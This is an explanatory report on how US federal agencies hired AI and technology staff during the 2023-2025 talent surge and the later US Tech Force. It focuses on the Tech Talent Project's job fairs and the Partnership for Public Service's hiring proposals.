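# Nonprofits in the US federal AI talent surge: the Tech Talent Project, the Partnership for Public Service and the Federation of American Scientists

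## The federal AI talent surge and how the government hires technologists

The National AI Talent Surge was a drive to hire artificial intelligence specialists into US federal agencies. President Joe Biden launched it on 30 October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on the development and use of AI. It ended in early 2025, after President Donald Trump revoked the order and, according to several former officials, the new administration pushed out most of the surge's recruits.

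Three nonprofits supported the surge. The Tech Talent Project led a coalition that ran virtual job fairs, called Tech to Gov, where agencies met technologists. The Partnership for Public Service advised agencies on hiring practice and trained officials. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed faster routes into government and ran some of its own.

Only an agency can appoint a federal employee, and it must follow rules set by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Much of what the nonprofits offered was a way to avoid a step in the hiring process or make it work better, so this section describes the steps first.

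### How an agency fills a job

An agency that wants to hire a data scientist usually starts by posting the job on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Applicants send a résumé and fill out a questionnaire rating their own experience with each task. Staff in the human resources (HR) office, who seldom know the field, check each résumé against the minimum requirements and then rank the applicants, largely by their self-ratings. Military veterans get preference in the ranking. The office sends the hiring manager a list of the top applicants, called a certificate, and the manager interviews and chooses from that list. The process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an early 2026 analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). A security clearance, if the job needs one, can take two to six months or more.

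The questionnaire is a weak point because an applicant who claims expertise in everything can outrank a specialist who answers carefully, and an HR generalist has little means of telling the two apart. The manager may then receive a certificate that lists nobody who can do the job, and the agency has to start again.

OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* says that an agency with this authority may appoint any qualified applicant after giving public notice of the job. Rating and ranking, veterans' preference and the "rule of three", which limited managers to the three highest-ranked applicants, do not apply. Someone must still decide who is qualified, and direct hire does not help an HR office recognise a good machine learning engineer.

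Schedule A lets agencies hire entirely outside the competitive process. It is one branch of the excepted service, the part of the civil service in which agencies can appoint people by simpler procedures and, within limits, set their own qualifications. Many of these appointments end after a fixed term, and the person who holds one normally has to compete for a permanent post like any outside applicant.

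In pooled hiring, several agencies share one job announcement and one assessment. This produces a shared certificate, a list of qualified candidates from which any participating agency can hire without repeating the work. The Competitive Service Act of 2015 gave agencies the legal basis for sharing these lists. Pooled hiring saves work only if agencies hire from the list, and they often do not.

The Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA) replaces applicants' self-ratings with assessments by experts in the field. The experts help HR staff define the job's requirements, then review résumés and interview applicants. Only applicants who pass reach the certificate. The competitive hiring rules, including veterans' preference, still apply, but the process takes the experts away from their own work for days. SME-QA works well with pooled hiring, which lets multiple agencies use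 the experts' assessments.

Federal agencies can also borrow people from universities, nonprofits, and state or local governments for a limited time, without hiring them as federal employees in the usual sense, through appointments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA appointments).

### What the executive order required

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) has the full text of section 10.2, "Increasing AI Talent in Government", which is mostly a list of tasks with deadlines. The White House's science and budget offices had 45 days to settle which missions most needed AI staff and what kinds of staff. Most of the remaining work fell to OPM:

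- within 60 days, review whether AI jobs needed a government-wide direct hire authority, and grant one if so;
- within 60 days, consider Schedule A appointments for the extra staff needed to carry out the order;
- within 90 days, coordinate a pooled hiring action "informed by subject-matter experts" and built on skills-based assessments;
- within 120 days, issue guidance on pay flexibilities;
- within 180 days, set policy on skills-based hiring and form a working group of HR professionals and technical recruiters.

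The 90-day task amounts to pooled hiring that includes something like SME-QA, though that name does not appear in the order. Agencies had to use every appropriate hiring authority they already held and take part in pooled hiring.

The same section created the AI and Tech Talent Task Force to speed up and track AI hiring. The White House Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy convened it with the science and budget offices. Its members came from OPM, the technology arm of the General Services Administration (GSA), the Presidential Personnel Office, the government's technology fellowships, and the councils of agencies' chief human capital, data and AI officers. The task force had only government members, and Section 10.2 gave outside organisations no formal role, so the three nonprofits could affect the surge only through partnership or persuasion.

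OPM granted both kinds of authority in December 2023. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* describes a direct hire authority through 2028 for IT specialists, computer scientists and computer engineers working on AI, and for management and program analysts in certain grades. By April 2024, the Task Force's list of eligible jobs also included data scientists and operations researchers.

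The Schedule A authority covered people who would support the order's implementation, for example by studying workforce needs or bringing technical staff on board, but not the technical AI jobs themselves. Sources disagree on how long these appointments could last. Government Executive, reporting on OPM's memo, gives a limit of two years, while the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gives four.

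Agencies used the new direct hire authority unevenly. According to the Task Force, about 30% of announcements for AI and AI-enabling jobs in the months after the order used direct hire. The Task Force highlighted the Department of Homeland Security's plan to recruit a 50-person AI Corps this way. An executive order cannot appropriate funds, so the Task Force pointed to the president's budget request for the next fiscal year, which included $5 million for technical recruiting at OPM and $20 million for AI and technology staff at the US Digital Service, a White House unit of senior technologists.

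### The hiring counts

The Task Force's report to the president, dated 26 April 2024, has the only detailed breakdown of the surge. Its figures cover "AI and AI-enabling" hires. AI-enabling roles are jobs other than AI engineering that AI work depends on, and the Task Force's examples include product managers, privacy lawyers and technical recruiters.

| Route | Hired, 30 Oct 2023 to 31 Mar 2024 | Planned, Apr to Aug 2024 | Planned, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 |
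|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | to be decided |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior, one year) | 21 | 13 | to be decided |
| US Digital Corps (early-career, two years) | 0 | 52 | to be decided |
| Agencies hiring directly | 150+ | none given | 500+ |
| Total | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

The agencies reported their own numbers, and the 500+ leaves out the Defense Department, which alone planned to hire more than 2,500 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal 2025. The surge as the Task Force counted it was therefore mostly civilian and small compared with the military's plans. The counts also depend on the choice of category. The US Digital Service took on 23 new technologists as part of the surge, but the table lists only one hire for it.

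The hiring process or budgets seem to have limited hiring, since there were plenty of applicants. In the two weeks after the order, the two GSA fellowships in the table received more than 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles. The US Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant expertise. Agencies told the Task Force that they needed over 350 people beyond the 500 they planned to hire to meet current needs, but only 172 people were hired in five months.

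In July 2024 the White House put the total at more than 200. On 12 November 2024 OPM (2024) reported that the surge had brought in over 250 "AI practitioners" in a year, but gave no breakdown. Agencies had already made 172 hires by March, and the 72 fellowship hires planned for the summer would have brought the total to 244, close to the November figure. Perhaps agencies hired few people directly after March, the fellowships hired fewer people than planned, or "AI practitioners" was a narrower category than "AI and AI-enabling".

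Lawfare gives the figure of 250 alongside the 500 hires that agencies had planned, but the 500 were additional hires, which the Task Force's table places between September 2024 and September 2025. The 250 therefore can't be read as half of the planned total. The administration changed little more than a third of the way through that period, so these figures don't show whether the agencies would have reached their target.

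### Revocation and dismissals

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the Task Force's legal basis. Three days later, as Fortune (2025) reported, he signed a replacement that required a review of every policy and action taken under Biden's order.

Bennett (2025), in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, a TIME report published on 28 April, cited multiple former officials who said that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the surge's recruits. Many lost their jobs when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed thousands of employees who were on probation or fixed terms. Others left when Musk's team absorbed the US Digital Service, or when Musk closed 18F, a GSA office that built digital services for other agencies.

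The surge's hiring methods had left its recruits vulnerable to dismissal. Nearly all of them were new federal employees, who serve a probationary period during which an agency can dismiss them with few rights of appeal. Fixed-term appointments bring people in quickly but also make them easy to remove.

It is uncertain how many of the hires remained in government. The only estimate comes from Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had run Tech to Gov before joining the government in early 2024. She told Bennett that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts and that about 10% of them remained. She had resigned 23 days into the new administration, so this is an informed guess from outside government. The White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

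*U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Corps graduated its largest class so far in July 2026. The fellowship lasts two years, so these fellows probably started in the summer of 2024, when the Corps planned to take on 52 AI and AI-enabling fellows. If a good part of that intake stayed to the end, Quirarte's figure of ten per cent of 250, or 25 people, was too low, at least for the fellows.

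### The US Tech Force

The new administration also wanted AI specialists. In April 2025 its budget director told agencies to recruit people with experience designing and deploying AI systems. On 15 December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a programme to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one to two years. It recruits mostly people early in their careers, along with experienced engineering managers from industry to lead them.

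The design borrows heavily from the routes described above. Fellows enter through Schedule A. OPM handles outreach and assessment, and posts shared job announcements that several agencies can hire from. Each agency makes its own appointments and pays for them. OPM listed 29 companies as initial partners, including Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. Partner companies can nominate employees, who must take unpaid leave or resign before they serve. The launch announcement named one nonprofit recruiting partner, the NobleReach Foundation, and none of the three organisations covered in this report. Newhouse (2026) noted in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had also used multi-agency postings and technology recruiting programmes.

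LawAI expected the Tech Force to have trouble because OPM selects the fellows but agencies hire and pay them. The Presidential Management Fellows, an older programme for early-career staff, had the same structure. In the ten years before it closed in 2025, on average half of the finalists OPM chose never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have deterred them, and slow hiring gave candidates time to go elsewhere. LawAI suggested that Congress fund the Tech Force directly and that OPM match fellows to agencies, much as medical graduates are matched to American hospitals, so that agencies would not compete for the same few people.

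OPM began offering Tech Force candidates to agencies around April 2026. In May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. By June about 60 had. On 17 November, OPM director Scott Kupor said "just about 500 engineers" had been onboarded and were working in agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Robles (2026) gave the same figure in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. The goal for the first cohort was 1,000.

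That is half the target and about twice the number reported for the surge's first year. The comparison with the surge is loose, because the Tech Force recruits software engineers, data analysts and cybersecurity staff for all kinds of modernisation work, while the surge figure covers only AI-related jobs. Some of the new recruits may also be filling gaps left by the 2025 dismissals.

Officials have spoken fairly openly about what slowed the programme. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said in June that onboarding takes too long even after the Tech Force has supplied a candidate. In August Pete Waterman, who directs the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was temporarily placed on administrative leave over the post. His complaint is consistent with the rules,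 because Schedule A, unlike direct hire authority, does not by itself set aside veterans' preference.

The US Digital Corps was designed to lead to a permanent federal job after two years, but the Tech Force was not. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, reported in November on a House bill that would give Tech Force fellows a quicker way to stay. OPM is also adding tracks for individual agencies, and Kupor has promised more. NASA Force began in March 2026, and the Pentagon's version followed in June, as Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*.

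In June 2026, Trump also gave OPM 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, made up of experts outside government who would help federal agencies with AI and national security when needed (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). That deadline passed in early October. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) overstates the instruction by referring to "establishing" the reserve. The memorandum doesn't set a size or budget for the reserve or specify whether its members would be federal employees, so it is unclear whether any of the hiring routes above would apply to them.

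## How the Tech Talent Project brings technologists and agencies together

Jennifer Anastasoff helped found the US Digital Service and left it in 2017. She told Government Executive for *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that people kept phoning her afterwards for help finding "tech people". Agencies wanted technologists and plenty of technologists were willing to serve, but no institution connected them. She co-founded the Tech Talent Project the same year with other technology leaders from the Obama and Trump White Houses.

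The project is best known for its job fairs, but it began by advising on senior appointments.

### Advice on leadership posts

*Tech Talent for 21st Century Government* (Partnership for Public Service and Tech Talent Project, 2020) names eight posts in each agency whose holders need to understand modern technology. The chief information officer, chief data officer and chief technology officer hold plainly technical posts. The other five are the deputy secretary, the general counsel, the chief human capital officer, the chief privacy officer and the heads of major programmes such as Medicare.

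The general counsel is the least obvious choice, but agency lawyers decide whether a new way of hiring or buying is lawful. Experience with product teams can help a general counsel find approaches that existing statutes allow, and a general counsel without it may misjudge the risks. The chief human capital officer can bring technical experts into the assessment of applicants. The two organisations pointed to pilots of this method, now called SME-QA, at the health department and the National Park Service.

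They also wanted technical experts to help the White House personnel office vet political appointees. Several technology leaders whom recent administrations had sought for government posts said that no interviewer had asked a question to test their technical knowledge. The recommendations are based on interviews with more than 100 current and former federal employees, and on well-known failures such as the 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov.

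Five months later, the Tech Talent Project turned this advice into briefings for whoever won the 2020 election. For its *Memos for a Tech Transition* (2020), more than 80 experts reviewed nine agencies and set out what a new administration should do in its first 200 days. The project gave both presidential campaigns the memos and a list of critical technical posts in each agency. The experts urged the next president to appoint chief information officers with modern technical experience, and to have the US Digital Service or a similar team vet candidates for technical posts.

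They also recommended an audit of security ratings under the Federal Information Security Management Act. Agencies rate their systems low, medium or high, and the experts thought excessive ratings kept agencies from adopting useful technology. They proposed moving unclassified systems from high to medium. That advice is debatable, because the breach of OPM's systems in 2014 and 2015, which the project and the Partnership had cited as a warning, affected 22.1 million records that were highly sensitive but unclassified.

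It is hard to tell how much the memos changed. On its page *Federal transitions*, the Tech Talent Project credits its 2020 work with supporting two later appointees: Ann Lewis, who led the GSA's technology arm, and Marcela Escobar-Alava, chief information officer of the Social Security Administration. Lewis's post is relevant to the AI talent surge because that arm ran two of the surge's fellowships and had a seat on the Task Force. But the project doesn't describe the support it gave either appointee, and candidates for such posts usually have many backers.

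### How a Tech to Gov event works

The job fairs began as a response to layoffs. American technology companies laid off more than 150,000 people in 2022 and another 60,000 in January 2023, according to FEDmanager's *Connecting Tech Talent with Opportunities to Serve in Government*. Seven nonprofits and an academic centre formed the Tech to Gov coalition to steer some of the laid-off workers into government, and dozens of volunteers organised the first fair in under two months. The project now lists 13 founding partners on its *Tech to Gov* page, including the Partnership for Public Service, FAS and the NobleReach Foundation, which later became a recruiting partner of the US Tech Force.

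Three organisations did most of the work. The Tech Talent Project led the coalition. The Volcker Alliance, a nonprofit that supports the public-sector workforce, had run virtual job fairs for several years and supplied the technology. OPM brought in the federal agencies. Angelica Quirarte, then the project's federal partnerships director, told FEDmanager that agencies might not have felt comfortable taking part without OPM.

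By October 2024 OPM had formalized the arrangement, contracting with the Tech Talent Project and the Volcker Alliance to run three fairs in fiscal 2025. The contract made the fairs more secure, but also dependent on OPM's continued interest.

Agencies reserve places for their recruiters at the fairs, and so many applied for the first one that the organisers started a waitlist. Agencies can also add a "TechToGov" tag to their job announcements. According to OPM's *USAJOBS Tech to Gov recruitment flyer*, tagged jobs appear together in one section of the federal jobs site, so candidates don't have to search through every government vacancy.

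Candidates register online for free, but places are limited. Tech to Gov's *Upcoming Events* shows that the October 2023 fair filled up and latecomers joined a waitlist. Most of the fairs were open to everyone from recent graduates to executives. The April 2024 fair was for people with AI or AI-enabling skills, and the Volcker Alliance's *Tech to Gov National Forum and Job Fair* (2024) asked for at least ten years of work experience. In the weeks before it, volunteers from four nonprofits offered candidates free 15-minute résumé reviews, which helps because federal résumés differ from those companies expect.

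The federal fairs were held online and lasted four hours. They included webinars in which officials described their work and people who had left technology companies explained how they got hired. In April 2024, the speakers included Mina Hsiang, head of the US Digital Service, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, and staff from the Department of Homeland Security and the state of Vermont demonstrated their technology.

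Candidates also had private one-to-one calls with agency recruiters. At the first fair, 242 recruiters and other representatives held 3,890 conversations, or about 16 each. Over four hours, each conversation could last at most 15 minutes on average, which is enough to rule someone out or arrange a second call but not to test technical skill. The October 2024 fair had almost the same ratio, with more than 3,000 conversations among just over 200 representatives. The number of recruiters therefore seems to limit how many people a fair can serve, which would explain the waitlists.

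Candidates can apply for jobs during the event, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported that some agencies assessed candidates and made tentative offers on the spot. These offers presumably depended on direct hire authority or excepted-service appointments, and candidates would still have to pass background checks.

Candidates at the April 2024 fair uploaded more than 1,000 résumés to a bank that agencies could search for the next six months, according to the Volcker Alliance's *Tech to Gov Job Fair Draws Over 800 Candidates*. Unlike a shared certificate, the bank is only a list of interested people. No expert has assessed them, and an agency still needs a lawful way to appoint anyone it finds there.

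A fair thus helps with the start of the hiring process. Anastasoff told Government Executive that technologists often can't understand federal job descriptions and that the long process puts them off. A recruiter can explain a job description in conversation, but that does little to shorten the process. She told FEDmanager that the government should aim to match the private sector, where hiring takes 30 to 60 days.

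### The events and their attendance

The fair that FEDmanager described took place on 18 January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the AI order. The organisers had hoped for 250 candidates and 20 agencies. The Volcker Alliance's *Alliance Partners on Southern Regional Tech to Gov Virtual Forum* describes a smaller regional fair they held that July. The autumn fair followed on 24 October, six days before the order. Of the fairs with federal employers, only those of April and October 2024 fell within the surge.

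| Date | Jobs on offer | Candidates | Agencies or employers | One-to-one conversations | Reported hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Jan 2023 | Federal, state and local | 1,887 | 55+ | 3,890 | – |
| 13 July 2023 | Mostly state and local, in the South | nearly 600 | 10+ expected | – | – |
| 24 Oct 2023 | Federal, state and local | 1,400+ | 47 | – | 100+ federal |
| 18 Apr 2024 | Federal, senior AI and AI-enabling | 800+ | 21 | 1,700+ | – |
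| 31 Oct 2024 | Federal | 2,000+ registered | 30 | 3,000+ | – |
| 20 Mar 2025 | Federal | apparently not held | – | – | – |
| 29 Apr 2025 | State and local, for people leaving federal service | – | 18 listed | – | – |
| 30 Oct 2025 | State and local | – | 15+ expected | – | – |
| 18 June 2026 | State Medicaid and digital services | – | 9 expected | – | – |

A dash means no figure is public. Almost all the attendance and conversation figures come from the organisers, and the agency figures for 2025 and 2026 come from announcements made before the events. The October 2024 figure counts registrations, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier attendance figures.

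Tech to Gov's *Federal Tech Hiring Initiative Sees Record-Breaking Demand* (2024) reports the results of that fair under a headline about "nearly 4,700 technologists seeking public service roles". Its text, however, gives more than 2,000 registrations and a waitlist of nearly 3,400, or about 5,400 in total. The headline number matches the total for the four earlier fairs, so the organisers may have reused it.

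### How many people got jobs

Only one fair has a hiring figure. The Task Force reported that 32 federal agencies promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 "prospective applicants" at the autumn 2023 event and made over 100 hires as a result.

The Task Force's figure of 4,500 for the autumn fair is too high to be attendance. The Volcker Alliance's *National Tech to Gov Forum & Job Fair Draws Hundreds of Candidates* puts attendance at just over 1,400. Adding the organisers' figures for the other three fairs held by July 2024 gives about 4,690, which fits the "nearly 4,700" attendees that Government Executive reported for all four. If 4,500 people had attended the autumn fair, the other three would have drawn about 200 between them, but the first of those drew 1,887. The Task Force may have counted people who registered or joined the waitlist, but it doesn't explain the number.

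One hundred hires is about 2% of the 4,500 people, or about 7% of the 1,400 attendees. The second rate better reflects what happened to people who took part, but it is still rough because "over a hundred" is a minimum and some of the attendees came to look for state and local jobs.

The number of hires is a little puzzling because it is at least as large as the number of roles on offer. Agencies would have had to fill nearly every role with someone from the fair within six months, although they were presumably considering other applicants too. This is possible, since a single job announcement can cover several vacancies. But the Task Force may also have counted anyone who attended and later got a federal job, including people who would have applied anyway.

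The Task Force also did not say that these were AI hires. It discussed the fair among events "focused on AI and AI-enabling talent", but the October event was open to designers, content strategists, data analysts and technical recruiters as well as engineers. The fair's 100 hires may overlap a good deal or hardly at all with the 150 or so people whom agencies hired directly in the surge's first five months.

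The April 2024 fair would be the best test of what Tech to Gov did for the surge, since it was the only one devoted to AI talent. The Task Force's report is dated eight days after the fair, too early to count hires, and no later figure is public. The surge's totals suggest that the fair led to few hires. If the government's technology fellowships took on as many people that summer as planned, they account for nearly all of the rise in reported AI hires between March and November 2024.

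In November 2024, Federal News Network's *Federal agencies hired 30,000 IT experts over last 4 years* reported that Tech to Gov fairs had helped 3,000 technologists "find work" over the past year. The article gives no source for this number, which is 30 times the Task Force's figure for the only fair with a count. The reporter may have mistaken conversations for jobs, since the October 2024 fair produced just over 3,000 conversations.

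OPM couldn't say how many people the first fair had led to jobs either. Its adviser Kyleigh Russ told Nextgov for *OPM's Event to Attract Laid Off Tech Workers Was Popular* (2023) that data would come in over the following months or year, but OPM does not seem to have published any. What the organisers did have was the recruiters' own labels for their conversations:

- 3% were interviews, or roughly 115 conversations;
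- 26% were screening calls, or about 1,000;
- 45% were "pipeline" conversations with people who might suit a later job;
- 25% were with people who were not a fit.

These labels suggest that a fair mainly produces a list of contacts. Dave Hinchman, a director at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told Nextgov that such events are a good way to build relationships but can waste resources if an agency hasn't worked out which skills it lacks. He added that nobody knew how many technology jobs the government needed to fill. The organisers' survey after the fair had encouraging results: 73% of candidates and 88% of employers who responded found it valuable. It had also made 67% of the candidates more interested in government work, by their own account, although the surge never lacked applicants.

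### The March 2025 fair and the turn to the states

In July 2024, after the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal the AI order, Government Executive asked Anastasoff what repeal would mean for hiring. She thought it would have an effect, because it matters to have "a president say it's important" to bring in technical staff, but she stressed that in her experience both parties had supported the work. When the new administration revoked the order in January 2025, it also froze federal hiring the same day and soon dismissed many of the people agencies had just recruited.

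The next Tech to Gov fair, which OPM was due to host on 20 March 2025, almost certainly did not take place, though there seems to be no public notice of cancellation. The Tech to Gov site listed the fair as upcoming, with registration not yet open, and its front page was last updated on 19 November 2024. The organisers had published attendance figures for every earlier fair but none for this one. Federal recruiters were also pulling out of similar events. In February, more than a dozen agencies withdrew from a career fair at New York University's law school, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Trump Hiring Freeze Has Agencies Ditching Law School Recruiting* (2025).

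Instead, the two nonprofits held a "Gov to Gov" job fair on 29 April 2025 for technologists leaving federal service. The Volcker Alliance's *Gov to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum + Job Fair* (2025) lists 18 employers, mostly state agencies, from Massachusetts and Pennsylvania to Texas and Utah. Tech to Gov returned under its old name that October, with only state and local government jobs.

The project had already published state editions of its *Memos for a Tech Transition* with the American Enterprise Institute, Georgetown University's Beeck Center and the think tank New America, to help new governors' teams through their first 200 days. Its recent work focuses on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which states run with federal money. From 1 January 2027 states must check whether some recipients meet new work requirements, and must review eligibility every six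 months. Many state agencies lack the technical staff to build the systems for this. In November 2025 the Digital Benefits Leadership Council's *HR1 Implementation Assistance TA Overview* listed the project among 11 organisations that offered states help with the change.

Under its Medicaid Delivery Innovation Initiative, the Tech Talent Project provides a state agency with a small team for seven weeks, at no cost to the state. The team spends two weeks on research, one week on site and four weeks helping staff make changes. It then recruits technologists for the agency from the project's network of more than 11,000 people and coaches those who take jobs. The project was working with eight states in 2026.

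This model has better evidence behind it than the job fairs do. The project cites a peer-reviewed study in *Health Affairs* of seven-week visits by US Digital Service teams to four states. The share of Medicaid renewals that states completed automatically rose by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the share of people who lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as missing paperwork, fell by 8.3 points. Those results come from the federal teams' work, though some team members later helped create the project's version. The study also didn't test the project's addition to the model, recruiting permanent staff so that the skills remain when the visitors leave.

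The June 2026 fair served the same purpose for experienced product managers, engineers and designers. Tech Jobs for Good's *National Tech to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum and Job Fair* advertised nine employers, all state Medicaid or digital services agencies. The project promised these agencies that it would vet candidates in advance, so recruiters could spend less time on people who were not a fit. Neither host has published attendance or hiring figures.

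The Tech Talent Project is assembling a coalition to write memos for the 2028 presidential transition and plans to begin the research in 2027. The memos will cover a new administration's first 100 days, rather than the first 200 as earlier memos did.

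## What the Partnership for Public Service proposed on AI jobs, assessment and training

The Partnership for Public Service worked mostly on how agencies describe jobs, how they test applicants and whether their managers can use the people they hire. The Partnership is a nonpartisan nonprofit that trains officials, advises agencies and has pressed for changes to civil service law for more than two decades. Its proposals on AI hiring build on an earlier study of how one small White House unit recruited engineers.

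### The US Digital Service as a model

In 2018 the Partnership published *Mobilizing Tech Talent*, in which Jennifer Anastasoff and Jennifer Smith describe recruiting at the US Digital Service. They had been the first two heads of its staffing office. They wrote that the standard practice at many agencies is to "post and pray", which means advertising a job online and waiting for people to apply. The Digital Service instead employed recruiters who knew the technology industry and got to know engineers before it had a specific job for them. It hired nearly 300 people in its first three years, about half of them through active recruiting.

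The unit also had its engineers write the interview questions for engineering candidates, including coding exercises, and score each candidate against a fixed list of skills. The leaders who decided whether a candidate was qualified were then responsible for that person's work. Anastasoff and Smith cited research showing that work samples and structured interviews best predict performance, while applicants' self-ratings predict little or nothing.

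The average time from application to offer fell from 152 business days in early 2015 to 53 by the end of that year and 34 in the spring of 2017. The last figure may be slightly too low, because data collection ended in August 2017, before some slower applications from that spring could have led to offers. But the average had stayed below 50 since the start of 2016.

The improvement covered only the steps the unit ran itself. Ordinary HR rules still governed salaries and background checks, which generally took another 40 to 60 days. A recruit therefore waited three months or more, close to the government-wide average of 106 days that the report cites. More than half of those who received an offer dropped out, mostly because this last stage was slow and confusing.

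The method was also expensive. By August 2017 the unit had a talent team of 15 for an organisation of 150, partly because 30 to 40% of its staff left each year. Few departments could afford that ratio. Anastasoff and Smith recommended specialised teams for large agencies that need many technologists, and suggested that other agencies adopt some of the unit's individual practices.

### The proposals for AI hiring

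After the AI order, the Partnership applied these lessons to the whole government. Its president, Max Stier, set out a first version of its recommendations in a letter to a House subcommittee in January 2024 (Partnership for Public Service, 2024). The Partnership sent a second set in March 2025, in response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan (Partnership for Public Service, 2025). A third set, *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies*, followed in January 2026 (Partnership for Public Service, 2026).

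| Proposal | Fault it addresses | Who would act | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the job series for AI work | AI jobs fall under several codes with different hiring rules and pay | Each agency, before it posts a job; Congress, for new standard series | 2024, 2025 |
| Use industry job titles | Candidates don't recognise government titles | Agencies and OPM | 2024, 2025 |
| Share position descriptions | Agencies lack a common set of descriptions | OPM, with the council of agency HR chiefs | 2024, 2025 |
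| Test skills | Degree rules exclude able people, and self-ratings don't identify them | Agency HR chiefs; Congress, for the money | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
| Hire early-career staff | Hiring only senior experts leaves nobody to succeed them | Agencies | 2025 |
| Hire or train recruiters | HR offices lack the time and skill to recruit technologists | The White House budget office and OPM; Congress, for the money | 2024, 2025, 2026 |
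| List the skills and posts needed over two years | Agencies and Congress don't know what is missing | Agencies, if Congress requires it | 2026 |

A job series is the occupational code of a federal post. The Partnership named four series that agencies use for AI work: IT specialist (2210), computer scientist (1550), computer engineer (0854) and program analyst (0343). It added that AI jobs go well beyond these. The code affects which hiring shortcuts an agency can use and what pay it can offer. For example, OPM's direct hire authority of December 2023 applied only to particular occupations, so an agency that chose the wrong code could lose this faster way to hire.

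The proposal on testing has partly become law. The Chance to Compete Act, which President Biden signed in December 2024, requires agencies to assess technical skills rather than rely on applicants' self-assessments. By 2026 the Partnership was asking mainly for money, because agencies had no budget for the tests and too few HR staff who understood technical hiring.

The case for early-career hiring rests on the age of the workforce. Anastasoff and Smith report that at the end of fiscal 2017, fewer than 3% of the government's full-time IT professionals were under 30, and 51% were 50 or older. The US Tech Force has since brought in younger technologists, but only for fixed terms.

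### Turning an "IT specialist" notice into an AI job announcement

A hypothetical example shows how the proposals would work together. A benefits agency wants to hire someone to build a model that finds disability claims with missing medical records. Its HR office reuses an old job notice for an "IT Specialist" who "supports enterprise systems". The notice requires a bachelor's degree and asks applicants to rate their own expertise. A machine learning engineer would probably skip it, while someone who runs a help desk could reasonably apply.

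Under the Partnership's approach, the agency would rewrite the notice in six steps:

1. **Define the work.** The hiring manager and an engineer list the tasks: prepare claims data, train the model, measure its mistakes and explain the results to claims staff. OPM's 2023 list of AI skills gives them a starting point.
2. **Choose the series.** HR compares the tasks with the IT specialist and computer scientist series. It checks which one qualifies for direct hire, what each pays and whether either has a degree requirement of its own.
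3. **Change the title and description.** The notice now advertises for a "Machine Learning Engineer, Disability Claims" and begins with what the person will build in the first year.
4. **Replace the degree.** Where the series allows it, applicants need to have trained and tested a model on real data, whether in a job, a bootcamp or a project of their own.
5. **Test the skill.** An engineer reviews the résumés. Applicants who pass get an hour to find the faults in a small model, then answer a fixed set of interview questions.
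6. **Widen the search.** The agency opens the job at a junior and a senior grade, and a recruiter contacts likely candidates. Other agencies can reuse the description and the test.

The new notice would attract better applicants and help the agency recognise them. It would take several days of the engineer's time. It wouldn't raise the salary or shorten the background check, so the agency could still lose people at the same point the Digital Service did.

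### From Biden to Trump

The Partnership's central ideas hardly changed between administrations. Its March 2025 comments repeat whole passages on job titles, degrees and shared descriptions from its 2024 letter. This was easy because skills-based hiring had support from both parties. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration had both worked towards it, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025).

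The Partnership changed some of its wording in 2025. In 2024 it had called for leaders who could make decisions about AI "effectively and responsibly", which became "effectively and appropriately". In its 2025 comments, it dropped a reference to talent in "underserved communities" and credited skills-based hiring to an order from "the first Trump administration". It also dropped the 2024 letter's section on an AI hiring surge and referred to "recent talent buildups". It did not mention the dismissals that had begun weeks before the comments.

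The 2025 comments also omitted some of the larger requests from 2024. The 2024 letter asked Congress to replace a pay system dating from 1949 with one based on market pay for each occupation, and to allow recruitment bonuses on the same basis. It also recommended remote work to attract technologists. Pay reform may have been left out in 2025 because the comments were addressed to the executive branch and only Congress can change the law. Pay reform returned in 2026, but remote work did not.

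By January 2026 the Partnership wanted each agency to report how the departures of 2025 had affected its technical workforce. It cited the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team where nearly everyone resigned in April 2025. It also asked Congress to make security clearances faster and more transparent, and to make it easier for technologists to move in and out of government, including through IPA appointments.

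### Ho's warning of a "talent blip"

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies the government's use of AI, warned that the "talent surge" could become a "talent blip" without a workforce forecast and an occupational series for AI. In the same comments to Nextgov/FCW, which Stanford Law School has excerpted, he praised OPM for authorising direct hire. But OPM was more than a year and a half late in meeting requirements of the AI in Government Act, a 2020 law.

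With a forecast of how many AI specialists they will need, agencies could budget for them after the first burst of hiring. A separate job series would give those specialists a common code, making them easier to count and compare across agencies.

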